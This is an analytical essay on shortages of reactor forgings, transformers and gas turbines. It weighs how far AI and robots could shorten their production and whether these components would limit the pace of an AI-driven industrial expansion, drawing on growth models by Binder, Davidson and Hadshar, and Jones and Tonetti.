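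This was a demonstration. Before using the method on a vessel for a customer's reactor, a manufacturer would still have to qualify the welding procedure and prove that inspectors can find any defects. The method doesn't produce the rings, so it would ease the forging shortage only if vendors used it to join smaller pieces that more forges can make.

Powder metallurgy makes steel parts without casting an ingot. Workers fill a shaped steel container with metal powder, remove the air and seal it. They then heat it under high gas pressure until the grains bond into solid metal, a process called hot isostatic pressing. The part has no large-scale segregation because the steel never freezes as one huge mass. The American nuclear code already permits one type of stainless steel made this way for certain pressure parts, such as valve bodies.

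Reactor vessel steel is harder to make from powder, because oxygen on the surface of the grains can reduce the steel's toughness. Researchers have made trial pieces of small reactor vessels, but no power reactor has a main vessel made this way. The largest chambers for pressing the powder are also only about two metres wide, so a manufacturer would have to build a larger one or make the vessel in sections and weld them together.

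### How much of the shortage becomes a higher price?

A single buyer can avoid the turbine queue by paying more for other equipment, but there is not yet enough of it for everyone. The investment bank Jefferies expects world demand for gas turbines to reach 129 GW in 2028, against manufacturing capacity of about 87 GW, Reuters reported. Bloom could fill 5 GW of the 42 GW gap if it used all its capacity, and Wärtsilä's recent orders from American data centres amount to about 2 GW a year. Together these would cover about a sixth of the gap. Other engine makers and solar farms would add more, and some of the demand may come from projects that will never go ahead.

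Bloom's growth suggests that fuel cells could cover much more of the shortage within a few years if they last as long as promised and buyers keep paying over $2,500 per kilowatt. Buyers of gas power equipment will therefore probably be able to get enough of it eventually by paying a higher price, but not by 2028. Until then, data centres can outbid other customers for the equipment that is available.

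Money helps less with large transformers and reactor forgings than with gas turbines. Connecting a large site to a high-voltage line still requires a large transformer, and every quick alternative uses some of the same bushings, copper or factory space. A utility that has chosen a large reactor can't yet buy a vessel made by one of the new methods at any price. It can order early, choose another reactor or generate its electricity some other way.

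## Which steps could AI and robots shorten, and which not?

In principle, AI and robots could remove most of the time it takes to make these components. Cooling, heat treatment, drying and similar processes probably account for about a tenth of production time or less. The rest is design, paperwork, skilled handwork, machining and waiting between steps. Companies reported large time savings on single steps in 2025 and 2026, but the time to make a whole product has fallen less. Buyers and regulators also need proof that a part made in a new way is sound.

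### Four kinds of step

The same four kinds of step occur in making a component and in building the plant that makes it.

| Kind of step | Making a component | Building a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking work | design, scheduling, test reports, finding the cause of a fault | layout, permit applications, choosing suppliers |
| Skilled handwork | winding coils, welding, assembly, moving an inspection probe | installing machines, pipes and cables |
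| Machine time | forging, machining, cutting core steel | digging foundations, lifting, making the machine tools |
| Physical processes | freezing, heat treatment, crystal growth, drying, endurance tests | hardening of concrete, trial castings |

AI software could speed up thinking work first, because doing so requires data and permission but little new equipment. Speeding up handwork also requires robots that can work safely inside a vessel or handle delicate paper insulation. Machine time depends on how fast a tool can cut or press and how many hours a week it runs. Engineers can speed up physical processes only by changing them or redesigning the part.

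### How long the physical processes must take

Heat leaves a solid in a time that grows with the square of its thickness:

characteristic time ≈ (half the thickness)² ÷ thermal diffusivity

Thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through a material, is about 7 square millimetres a second for hot steel. At that rate, the centre of an ingot 4 metres across would take about 3.3 days to lose about 90% of its excess heat, even if the surface stayed cold. Forges often cool large pieces more slowly, because the outside could crack if it shrank much faster than the inside.

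Freezing also takes less than a week. *The Mathematical Model and Simulation of Macrosegregation during Solidification Process* (2012) puts the time for a 600-tonne ingot at about 68 hours, about a day less than the estimate from Chvorinov's rule.

A finished vessel wall is much thinner than the ingot, and one 25 centimetres thick has a characteristic time of less than 40 minutes. Heat treatment lasts longer than this because the steel's internal structure takes time to change. In *Fracture Toughness Analysis of Ni–Cr–Mo Low-Alloy Steel for Advanced Nuclear Power*, a forging of the usual vessel steel spent four hours at 880°C and then about 20 hours at 650°C.

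One large ring needs at least three to five weeks, roughly: three or four days for the steel to solidify, one to two weeks for several reheats, another week or two for slow cooling after forging, and three or four days for heat treatment. A works with enough furnaces could process all the rings for a vessel at once. Heating the vessel again after welding and cladding might bring the total to two or three months.

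The next table gives similar estimates for a transformer and a turbine blade. The minimums are rough and assume current methods with no waiting between steps.

| Component | Main physical processes | Rough minimum | Present production time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure vessel | freezing, reheating, slow cooling, heat treatment | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 years |
| Large power transformer | drying the insulation, soaking it in oil | 2 to 4 weeks | about a year |
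| Turbine blade | drying the ceramic shell, growing the crystal, heat treatment | 2 to 3 weeks | 60 to 90 weeks for some blades |

The figure for blades probably includes some queuing time, so the true gap is smaller. Even so, physical processes take up only a small part of the production time for any of the three.

Engineers can also lower the minimum by changing the process. *12Cr2Mo1V Steel for Free-Forged Hydrogenation Reactor Shells*, a review of steel for large petrochemical vessels, lists hollow ingots as a casting option. A hollow ingot with a 1.3-metre wall that cools from both sides has a characteristic time of about 17 hours, compared with 6.6 days for the solid ingot. Electron-beam welding can save far more time, and took Sheffield Forgemasters less than a day instead of about a year. AI might help engineers find and test more changes like these.

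### What fills the rest of the time

Many expensive machines stand idle at night and on weekends. A factory with a single 40-hour shift uses its machines for less than a quarter of the week. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has a custom drill for the 4,500 tubes in each of its steam generators. If each tube needed ten minutes of drilling (an invented figure), the job would take 750 hours, or almost 19 weeks on one shift. A robot that could load the drill, change its tools and check the results at night and on weekends would cut that to about a month.

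Welding the inner seam of a steam generator is also slow because the welder can stay in the heat only for short shifts. A robot could keep welding, but the three-day job would still need pauses for inspection.

Parts also spend a lot of time waiting. In July the aircraft engine maker GE Aerospace (2026) told investors that its factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, had cut the production lead time for one fighter engine component by roughly 60%. The factory combined several process steps and reduced the distance its operators travelled. Faster machining may have helped, but such a large saving suggests that the component had spent much of that time waiting or in transit.

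Heavy components wait for similar reasons. A ring may need a crane that is moving another ring, or a furnace that is already full. Work may also stop until the customer's inspector arrives to watch a test. Better scheduling could remove some of these waits, but to keep a furnace available at all times, a factory has to own more furnaces than it needs on average.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one kind of work helps less than people might expect, because the other work still takes as long as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about programs in 1967. His law also applies to production steps that follow one another:

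new time = old time × (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up)

Here "share" is the fraction of the original time spent on the step that is sped up. If thinking work takes 25% of a 36-month wait, even AI that did it instantly would only cut the wait to 27 months.

The following example divides 36 months of production into 9 months of thinking work, 12 of handwork, 12 of machine time and 3 of physical processes. These shares are illustrative. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above it.

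| Improvement | Months left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1 |
| AI makes thinking work instant | 27 | 1.3 times |
| Robots do the handwork three times as fast | 19 | 1.9 times |
| Machine time halves | 13 | 2.8 times |
| Everything except the physical processes is instant | 3 | 12 times |

A company saves the most time by speeding up every kind of work. Automating only office work saves much less, as the top rows of the table show. The calculation assumes that the steps don't overlap. If designers already work on one part while machinists make another, faster design saves even less.

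GE Aerospace cut the final assembly time for one engine model by nearly 50% at its largest repair works, in Brazil. This and similar changes shortened the whole repair visit by only about a week. For comparison, a repair visit for the company's newer LEAP engines takes around 100 days.

The law must be applied carefully when a wait includes a queue. Suppose a transformer buyer waits 36 months, 24 in the queue and 12 in production. If AI removes three months of design work but the factory finishes no more units a year, the buyer saves three months. If robots let the factory finish 50% more units a year, the queue falls from 24 months to 16, so the buyer saves eight months even if each transformer takes as long to make as before. Automation therefore helps buyers most at the step that limits the factory's output.

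### What companies reported in 2025 and 2026

GE Vernova gained useful skills but few people when it bought Robotech Automation. Robotech, based near Montreal, has about 35 employees (GE Vernova, 2026), compared with about 85,000 at GE Vernova. Before the purchase, the two companies were already working together at factories in Schenectady, New York, and Charleroi, Pennsylvania. GE Vernova told investors in July that automation was adding capacity at its existing gas turbine factories, but it didn't say how much.

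Switchgear connects and disconnects parts of the grid. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 air-insulated switchgear units in 2025 and planned to ship about 10,500 in 2026, an increase of 17%. It credited the increase to extra shifts, more efficient working methods and robots, so the robots' contribution could be small. The company expects its spending on AI, robotics and automation to raise productivity over the medium and long term.

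GE Vernova also reports that about 200 improvement events during one "Kaizen Week" removed more than 480 days of production time, an average of about 2.4 days per event. The total combines savings from many different tasks, so no customer's wait fell by anything close to 480 days. The company credits the savings to its workers' improvement projects, and AI may have played no part.

GE Aerospace's turbine airfoil team sends suppliers "demand signals" to tell them what parts it needs. The company says the team simplified this process and then automated it with AI, which halved the number of signals and cut processing time by nearly 90% across 190 parts. These figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of the simplification.

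Faster processing did not end the shortage of parts. In the same quarter, the company's backlog of late spare parts grew by 20%, even though its spare parts sales were more than 25% higher than a year earlier. Clearer orders can help a foundry choose what to cast first, but filling them still takes furnaces, workers and castings without defects.

GE Aerospace also reported that a new 3D inspection method cut inspection time by 90% at GKN, which supplies fan cases for its engines. It reported this only a week after the workshops that produced the result, and was still working to make the improvement last. If inspection had taken a tenth of total production time, the new method would have shortened production by 9%.

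Transformer design could gain more from AI because factories build most designs only once. Software can compare thousands of combinations of core size, wire and insulation, then prepare the drawings. But manufacturers have done this with computers for decades, so the gain from AI may be modest. Customers also have to approve the drawings. If design and approval each took six weeks, instant design would still leave six weeks for approval.

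For turbine castings, AI could compare each rejected blade with records of its core, mould and furnace temperatures. Small improvements at every step multiply, so the possible gain is large. Greenwich Capital Group's *Why Casting Is the Hidden Bottleneck in Aerospace & Defense* says yields are inherently unpredictable and that even the best foundries struggle with pores and cracks, but the firm, which advises on company sales, gives no yield data to support this. AI may be able to reduce the variation if it comes from causes that better sensors could measure.

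AI is also well suited to nuclear paperwork. It could gather test certificates, compare them with the construction code and find missing entries before an auditor does. It might have detected suspicious patterns in the records at Creusot or the Japan Steel Works subsidiary. But if a forge has invented a test result, someone still has to test the steel.

### Can AI learn a foundry's skills?

AI can learn some industrial skills quickly when a factory produces plenty of data. GE Appliances has spent more than a decade adding cameras and sensors to its plants, which now generate millions of lines of data a day, according to NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026). Bill Good, the company's head of manufacturing, has nearly 40 years of experience and says AI has narrowed the gap between veterans like him and people with five years on the job.

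A heavy forge makes far fewer parts than an oven factory, which makes the same products over and over and finds most mistakes within minutes. Japan Steel Works averaged about 57 forgings a year for reactor vessels and steam generators between 1974 and 2010, in many different shapes. A forge may also learn of a flaw only weeks after the pour, when the cause is harder to trace.

Statistics show how much this matters. Suppose a works thinks a new method will halve its scrap rate from 20% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in a standard statistical test, it needs roughly this many castings with each method:

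number ≈ 7.8 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 200

A foundry that casts 50 blades a day could make 400 in eight days, while a forge that pours 20 large ingots of one type a year would need 20 years to pour that many.

An AI system could learn faster than this if it used more than a pass-or-fail result for each part. A detailed ultrasound scan, for example, can show where flaws form and how large they are. Small test pieces and simulations can add information. The system could also learn from several plants' records if competing companies agreed to share them. But large ingots contain flaws that rarely appear in small ones, so some learning will still require full-size trials.

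Once an AI system has learned a skill, a company can copy that skill to every plant it owns. This would be a major advantage over training engineers for five to ten years at each site. Once one robot has learned to wind a coil well, robots in ten factories could soon do the same, if the factories have the same machines and materials.

But a better method may need new approval, because a customer's approval of an aerospace casting usually covers the process as well as the part, as Greenwich Capital Group explains. If AI recommends a different furnace setting, the foundry may have to cast and test new samples before it can sell the parts. This could make frequent small improvements, which are normal in software, slow and expensive. Customers could reduce the need for new approvals by approving a range of settings in advance.

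### Which tests could simulation replace?

Simulation can replace some design tests because engineers understand many of the forces involved. The American nuclear code already lets designers calculate the stresses in a vessel instead of loading a test vessel until it breaks. The international transformer standard lets manufacturers show by calculation that a design can survive a short circuit, partly by comparing it with transformers that have passed a real test.

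Tests on the finished item are meant to find manufacturing faults, such as a scrap of metal that a worker left in a transformer's windings. A simulation of a perfect transformer can't reveal such faults, so simulation can't replace the high-voltage tests on a finished transformer, or the pressure test and weld inspections on a finished reactor vessel. Sensors that record every stage of production might justify fewer checks, but regulators would need evidence that these sensors catch the same faults.

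The French regulator's decision on the Flamanville vessel depended on load calculations and toughness tests. Faster computers could have shortened the calculations, but the tests still needed real steel with a similar fault.

Simulations of large ingots need similar checks. *The Mathematical Model and Simulation of Macrosegregation during Solidification Process* predicts that the carbon content near the centre line in the top fifth of a 600-tonne ingot is more than twice the average. A forge could use this result to decide how much of the top to remove, but a wrong prediction could leave brittle steel in a reactor part. For *Evolution of A-Type Macrosegregation in Large Size Steel Ingot After Multistep Forging*, Canadian researchers combined a simulation with measurements on a 40-tonne ingot. They etched the forged steel along its length to reveal the segregation. After enough such comparisons,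 forges might be able to rely on the model for similar ingots and cut up fewer of them.

Endurance tests are harder to replace because they look for slow damage that engineers may not have predicted. Some can run faster at a higher temperature. For creep, a common approximation called the Larson–Miller relation treats two tests under the same load as equivalent if this quantity is equal:

temperature in kelvin × (20 + log₁₀ of the hours to failure)

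By this rule, an alloy that would last 30,000 hours at 900°C lasts about 3,000 hours at 950°C and 360 hours at 1,000°C. Testing at the higher temperatures therefore cuts a test of more than three years to four months or two weeks. The shortest test is also the least reliable, because very hot metal can fail in ways it wouldn't at normal operating temperatures.

Real turbines also start, stop and burn fuel of varying quality, which damages blades in ways that a simple creep test misses. The full effect of a new blade design may not be clear until a turbine's first major outage, which comes after four years for GE Vernova's largest models. AI could analyse the first signs of wear earlier and help identify which blades to remove, but a cautious insurer might still want a complete four-year run.

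### Building the plant faster

AI could prepare layouts, permit applications and training material for a new plant much faster. But a company that has decided to expand often has to wait for machines. WAMC's *GE Vernova celebrates major investments in clean energy* (2025) describes an expansion at the Schenectady works, where new equipment was to raise capacity by about 30%. GE Vernova had already placed the orders in January 2025, but three of the machines would take up to 18 months to arrive. Plant leader Brian Carlson said the company was pressing its suppliers to deliver sooner.

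Robots could speed up installation as well as production. Suppose the machines for a new transformer line take three years to arrive, and installing them and making the first units takes another year. If robots halve that last year, the line is ready after three and a half years instead of four. Concrete sets a smaller limit. Engineers usually judge its strength 28 days after pouring, though builders can often start other work sooner.

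The companies that make the machines could also use AI and robots, which might shorten the three years. But the machines contain large castings, bearings and electronics, each with its own queue and production time. A new plant would open much sooner only if the suppliers of these parts also became faster.

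## Would these components set the pace of an AI-driven industrial ramp?

These components would probably set the pace for the first two or three years, because nearly all the forgings, transformers and turbines delivered in that time would have to come from existing plants. After that, the pace would depend on how early companies start building new plants and how quickly they can finish them. Some researchers expect a fully automated economy to double its output about once a year. If a scarce component had no substitute and its makers needed four years to add capacity, doubling could take closer to three years.

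### The case for very fast growth

Today a company that builds a second factory also has to find workers for it. If AI could control robots as well as people control their own hands, factories could build their own robot workers, and each round of growth would provide the means for the next. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in their research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

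Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up before there are many robots. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example through phones with cameras and microphones, and reorganise whole firms. They estimate that this could double each worker's output, make firms three times as productive and double the number of manual workers as people leave office jobs. Together, these gains would multiply today's output by twelve, which they round to ten.

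Tenfold growth seems too high for plants whose equipment limits their output. A foundry with better instructions might scrap fewer blades, but each furnace still holds a fixed number of moulds. Damon Binder, who also expects very fast growth, assumes a much smaller gain from better management. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap.

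Next, robots would build factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, who produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of their physical capital and so would need about two years to produce that much capital again. Better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the necessary factories can't be built in a few weeks. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers who make robots expensive.

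*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation and gets a doubling time of months, but only if factory construction time is not a bottleneck. For heavy components, that condition is the main point in dispute. Davidson and Hadshar, who describe their note as rough, also warn that one slowly improving type of capital could hold back all the others.

### Binder's calculation

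The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that production methods stay the same.

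With no consumption, the goods an industry makes can go to only three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + new equipment

Suppose an economy has a single industry that makes $100 of goods a year with $80 of capital (invented figures). If $45 goes on materials and $7 on replacements, $48 is left for new equipment. Capital then grows at 48 ÷ 80, or 0.6 a year, and output doubles in about 14 months. With hundreds of industries, Binder has to find the mix in which they all grow together as fast as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to do this.

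The mix of industries that grows fastest contains far more heavy industry than today's economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The industries that make presses and turbines would therefore at first have to grow much faster than the rest of the economy.

Binder also allows for the time between producing capital goods and putting them to use. The table converts some of his growth rates into doubling times. He assumes here that plants run around the clock and that owners reinvest all output.

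| Average wait for equipment | No wait for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |

Each wait is an average over all the materials in a project. Because builders use materials gradually, Binder puts the average wait at about half the construction time. A two-year wait therefore corresponds to a four-year project. If owners reinvested only half their output and people consumed the rest, the economy would double every 20 months instead of every year.

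These doubling times apply once the economy has the right mix of industries. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also calculates the fastest way to reach that mix from today's economy without letting consumption fall. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months because the United States now produces very little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity takes the longest of the important sectors because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. With plants running around the clock, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years if new capital can be used immediately, and in about four years with realistic construction times. The next doubling takes about two more years.

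Binder's schedule would be hard to meet with gas turbines alone. The United States uses an average of roughly 500 GW of electricity, and doubling that with gas-fired stations that run 90% of the time would take about 550 GW of new capacity. Jefferies expects the world's turbine makers to be able to produce about 87 GW in 2028. At that rate, the new stations would take their entire output for more than six years, or a little over four if steam turbines driven by the exhaust supplied a third of the power. Other countries would want turbines too. Keeping to the schedule would therefore require turbine makers to expand far beyond their present plans, or solar panels and other sources to supply much of the power.

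Binder calculates the fastest growth possible with current production methods if every industry grows at the same rate. The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

### What an industry average hides

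Even a table with 402 industries groups very different plants together. American statistics, for example, put 400-tonne transformers in the same industry as the small ones on street poles. The capital data are coarser, because Binder's detailed industries take their capital per dollar of output from about 70 broader groups, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A forge with a giant press is therefore assigned the same capital per dollar of output as an ordinary metalworking shop in the same group.

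Suppose an industry has 100 plants of equal size. Ninety-eight can double their capacity in a year, while the two that make the largest parts need four years. Those two raise the average doubling time only to 1.06 years. But if every new power station needs a part from one of them, the other 98 can't make up the shortfall.

When a reader suggested that chip production would be the bottleneck, Binder was sceptical but said he might have missed such bottlenecks because they were "hidden within a larger sector".

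The calculation also leaves out queues. In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder bases equipment delays on how long an item takes to make, which he puts at three months for a power transformer. He excludes the backlogs for turbines and transformers because they reflect "queue depth, not build time". This is reasonable for long-run growth, since a queue disappears once capacity catches up with orders, but it removes the main cause of delay in the first few years. Three months is also much less than the year or so that a large transformer takes today.

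### The case for slower growth

If a product needs several inputs, a shortage of one can make extra supplies of the others almost useless. Two Stanford economists have built a model of growth around this idea. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the scarcest inputs "weak links". A simplified version of their formula, with made-up weights of 95% and 5%, is:

output = [0.95 × (other inputs)ʳ + 0.05 × (scarce input)ʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

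The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and the scarce one stays there while the other grows without limit. Output can then never exceed:

maximum output = 20^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, output could grow 20-fold. At 0.2, it could only about double, and at 0.1 it could rise by no more than 40%. A component that accounts for a small share of costs can therefore barely limit growth or almost stop it, depending on how well buyers can do without it. In the short run, large transformers are probably near the bottom of this range, because a finished power station can't feed the high-voltage grid without one. Over several years, engineers can redesign the station or build something else, so the elasticity should be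 higher.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

In the simulations, however, the weak links are tasks that people do, and human productivity improves slowly. Companies can relieve a shortage of forges by building more, so the simulations don't show that heavy components would restrain growth for decades. But they show why automating most of the work may bring little growth until the last scarce input becomes plentiful.

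Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises projections that assume output rises in proportion to capital, without diminishing returns. A shortage of components could cause diminishing returns, since a tenth data centre produces nothing if there are transformers for only nine. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by the research institute Epoch AI, considers limits on other inputs among the factors that could affect growth.

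In response to the weak-link argument, Binder says that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. His argument works less well for heavy components. An office worker may be able to learn a factory job in months, but a car plant can't forge a vessel ring. In his own model of the transition, reusing existing buildings and equipment brings the doubling of electricity output forward by a few months at most.

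*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent economic model in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. For heavy industry, those tasks would have to include building new forges and foundries.

### A shortage of robot parts

Robot production would also run short of components. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares the parts in each type of robot with world production of those parts. The scarcest are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer production would support at most about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so output could grow roughly 30-fold before reaching this limit.

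Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a sudden rise in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold. If demand rose suddenly at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they might be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year if reducer makers expanded aggressively. This forecast assumes human engineers and managers run the expansion.

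Makers of reducers can expand more easily than heavy forges because reducers are small and don't require giant presses. Past emergencies also offer mixed evidence on how fast industry can expand. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, according to Denain and Rivière. Carmakers converted existing plants to make military vehicles. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with massive government funding.

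### How a gestation lag slows growth

A simple formula shows how much a slow start-up matters. Suppose the makers of a scarce component start building new capacity in proportion to what they already have, at a rate *a*, and each new plant opens *T* years later. In steady growth:

g = a × exp(−gT)

Here *g* is the growth rate, and exp(−gT) is the size of the industry *T* years ago as a fraction of its size today. The doubling time is 0.69 ÷ g. Binder uses the same relationship for a one-sector economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

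With no lag and *a* at 0.69 a year, capacity doubles every year. If each plant takes two years to open, capacity doubles only every two years. At that pace, the industry was half its present size when its owners started the plants that open today, so new capacity arrives at half of 0.69, or about 0.35 a year, which is the rate that doubles an industry in two years.

| Rate at which makers start new capacity | No lag | 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 4-year lag |
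|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 a year | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.39 a year (twice as fast) | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 6.9 a year (ten times as fast) | 0.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

Cheaper or more productive factories help much less when the lag is long. With no lag, an industry that starts building new capacity at ten times the rate doubles ten times as fast. With a four-year lag, the same change only cuts the doubling time from 2.7 years to 1.1.

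The top row describes an economy that reinvests everything it makes. If its owners reinvested half, then with a four-year lag, doubling would take four years. The table gives the pace of the whole expansion only if the scarce component has no substitute. If buyers can switch, the rest of industry can grow faster than the component's supply.

Makers could also overcome the lag by building plants for future demand. If a plant takes four years to build and the economy doubles every year, demand will be 16 times larger by the time the plant opens. To keep up, makers would have to start building new capacity each year equal to 11 times what they already have (0.69 × 16). A company that makes 20 GW of turbines a year would have to start about 220 GW of yearly capacity. GE Vernova plans to add 10 GW by 2030.

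This might still be affordable. If plants for heavy components made up 0.1% of the economy's capital (another invented figure), building them four years ahead would raise their effective share to 1.6%. Long delays in a very small industry therefore barely slow the economy in Binder's full model. But the model includes a planner who knows what the economy will need, whereas real suppliers would have to commit the money years before most of their customers existed.

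### Factories and AI improve at different speeds

AI researchers often measure progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, defined as the time skilled people need to do them. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this length doubles about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. Anthropic gave "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the most recent progress is hard to measure.

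If this trend continued, task length would grow 64-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in four. An industry that doubled every 2.7 years would grow less than threefold in four years. Task length doesn't measure economic output, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But a company that orders factory equipment today will probably have far more capable AI when the plant opens than it had when it designed the plant.

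A developer can also run many copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, while Davidson and Hadshar expect that producing millions of robots will take years, even after someone perfects the design. AI might therefore become able to do most industrial work while many of the plants it needs are still under construction.

### The first few years

Suppose AI and robots became able to do nearly all industrial work at the start of 2027. At today's lead times, a transformer ordered then would arrive around mid-2029, and a new transformer line would open between 2030 and 2032. GE Vernova has promised most of its turbine slots through 2030. A large new forging shop could take until about 2031.

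Until the first new plants opened, most extra output would have to come from running existing ones for longer hours and with less waste. In Binder's transition model, running plants around the clock cuts the time needed to double electricity output from 4.3 years to 2.4, before construction delays. Heavy plants may gain less, because a furnace that already runs day and night can't work more hours.

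The first new plants would start opening in about the third or fourth year. Robots could then help build the next ones, and the machinery makers would also have expanded. The original queue would matter less than how fast suppliers could keep adding plants.

### What could change the pace

If gas turbines ran short, substitutes could keep the economy growing, but more slowly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that runs on fossil fuels doubles in about 11 months, compared with 17 months on nuclear power and 18 on solar panels with four hours of batteries. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar economy would probably take longer than 18 months to double. Both alternatives would also add to the demand for transformers or heavy forgings.

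The gestation lag could also shrink. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could put up most industrial buildings in three to six months. Denain and Rivière found that new factories can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually take at least two years in the West. The best examples in heavy forging are slower, at about 18 months for a medium-sized press and four years for the expansion at Muroran. Cooling and heat treatment take only a few months, so there is no obvious physical reason for a new forge to take four years. But nobody has built one in a year, and a giant press itself contains huge castings and forgings. Cutting the lag from four years to one would shorten the doubling time from 2.7 years to 1.6.

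An automated sector could grow quickly even before total output increased if its orders were filled first. Data centres account for about 20% of the turbine capacity that GE Vernova has under contract. If they took all of it, their supply would grow fivefold, a little more than two doublings, without any new factories. A sector that started with 1% could double more than six times. The sector could outbid other customers, or a government could put its orders first, as governments did in wartime. Other buyers would then be left short, possibly including the utilities that power the mines and steelworks the expansion depends on.

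Suppliers would also have to believe that demand will last. Once robots could pay for themselves in months, the demand would be obvious. But plants that open in the first few years of such a boom must be under construction before it starts, when suppliers still remember the last bust. An AI company or government that expected the boom could pay for these plants in advance. The whole expansion at Japan Steel Works cost less than a quarter of the charge SoftBank took for changing its data centre plans.
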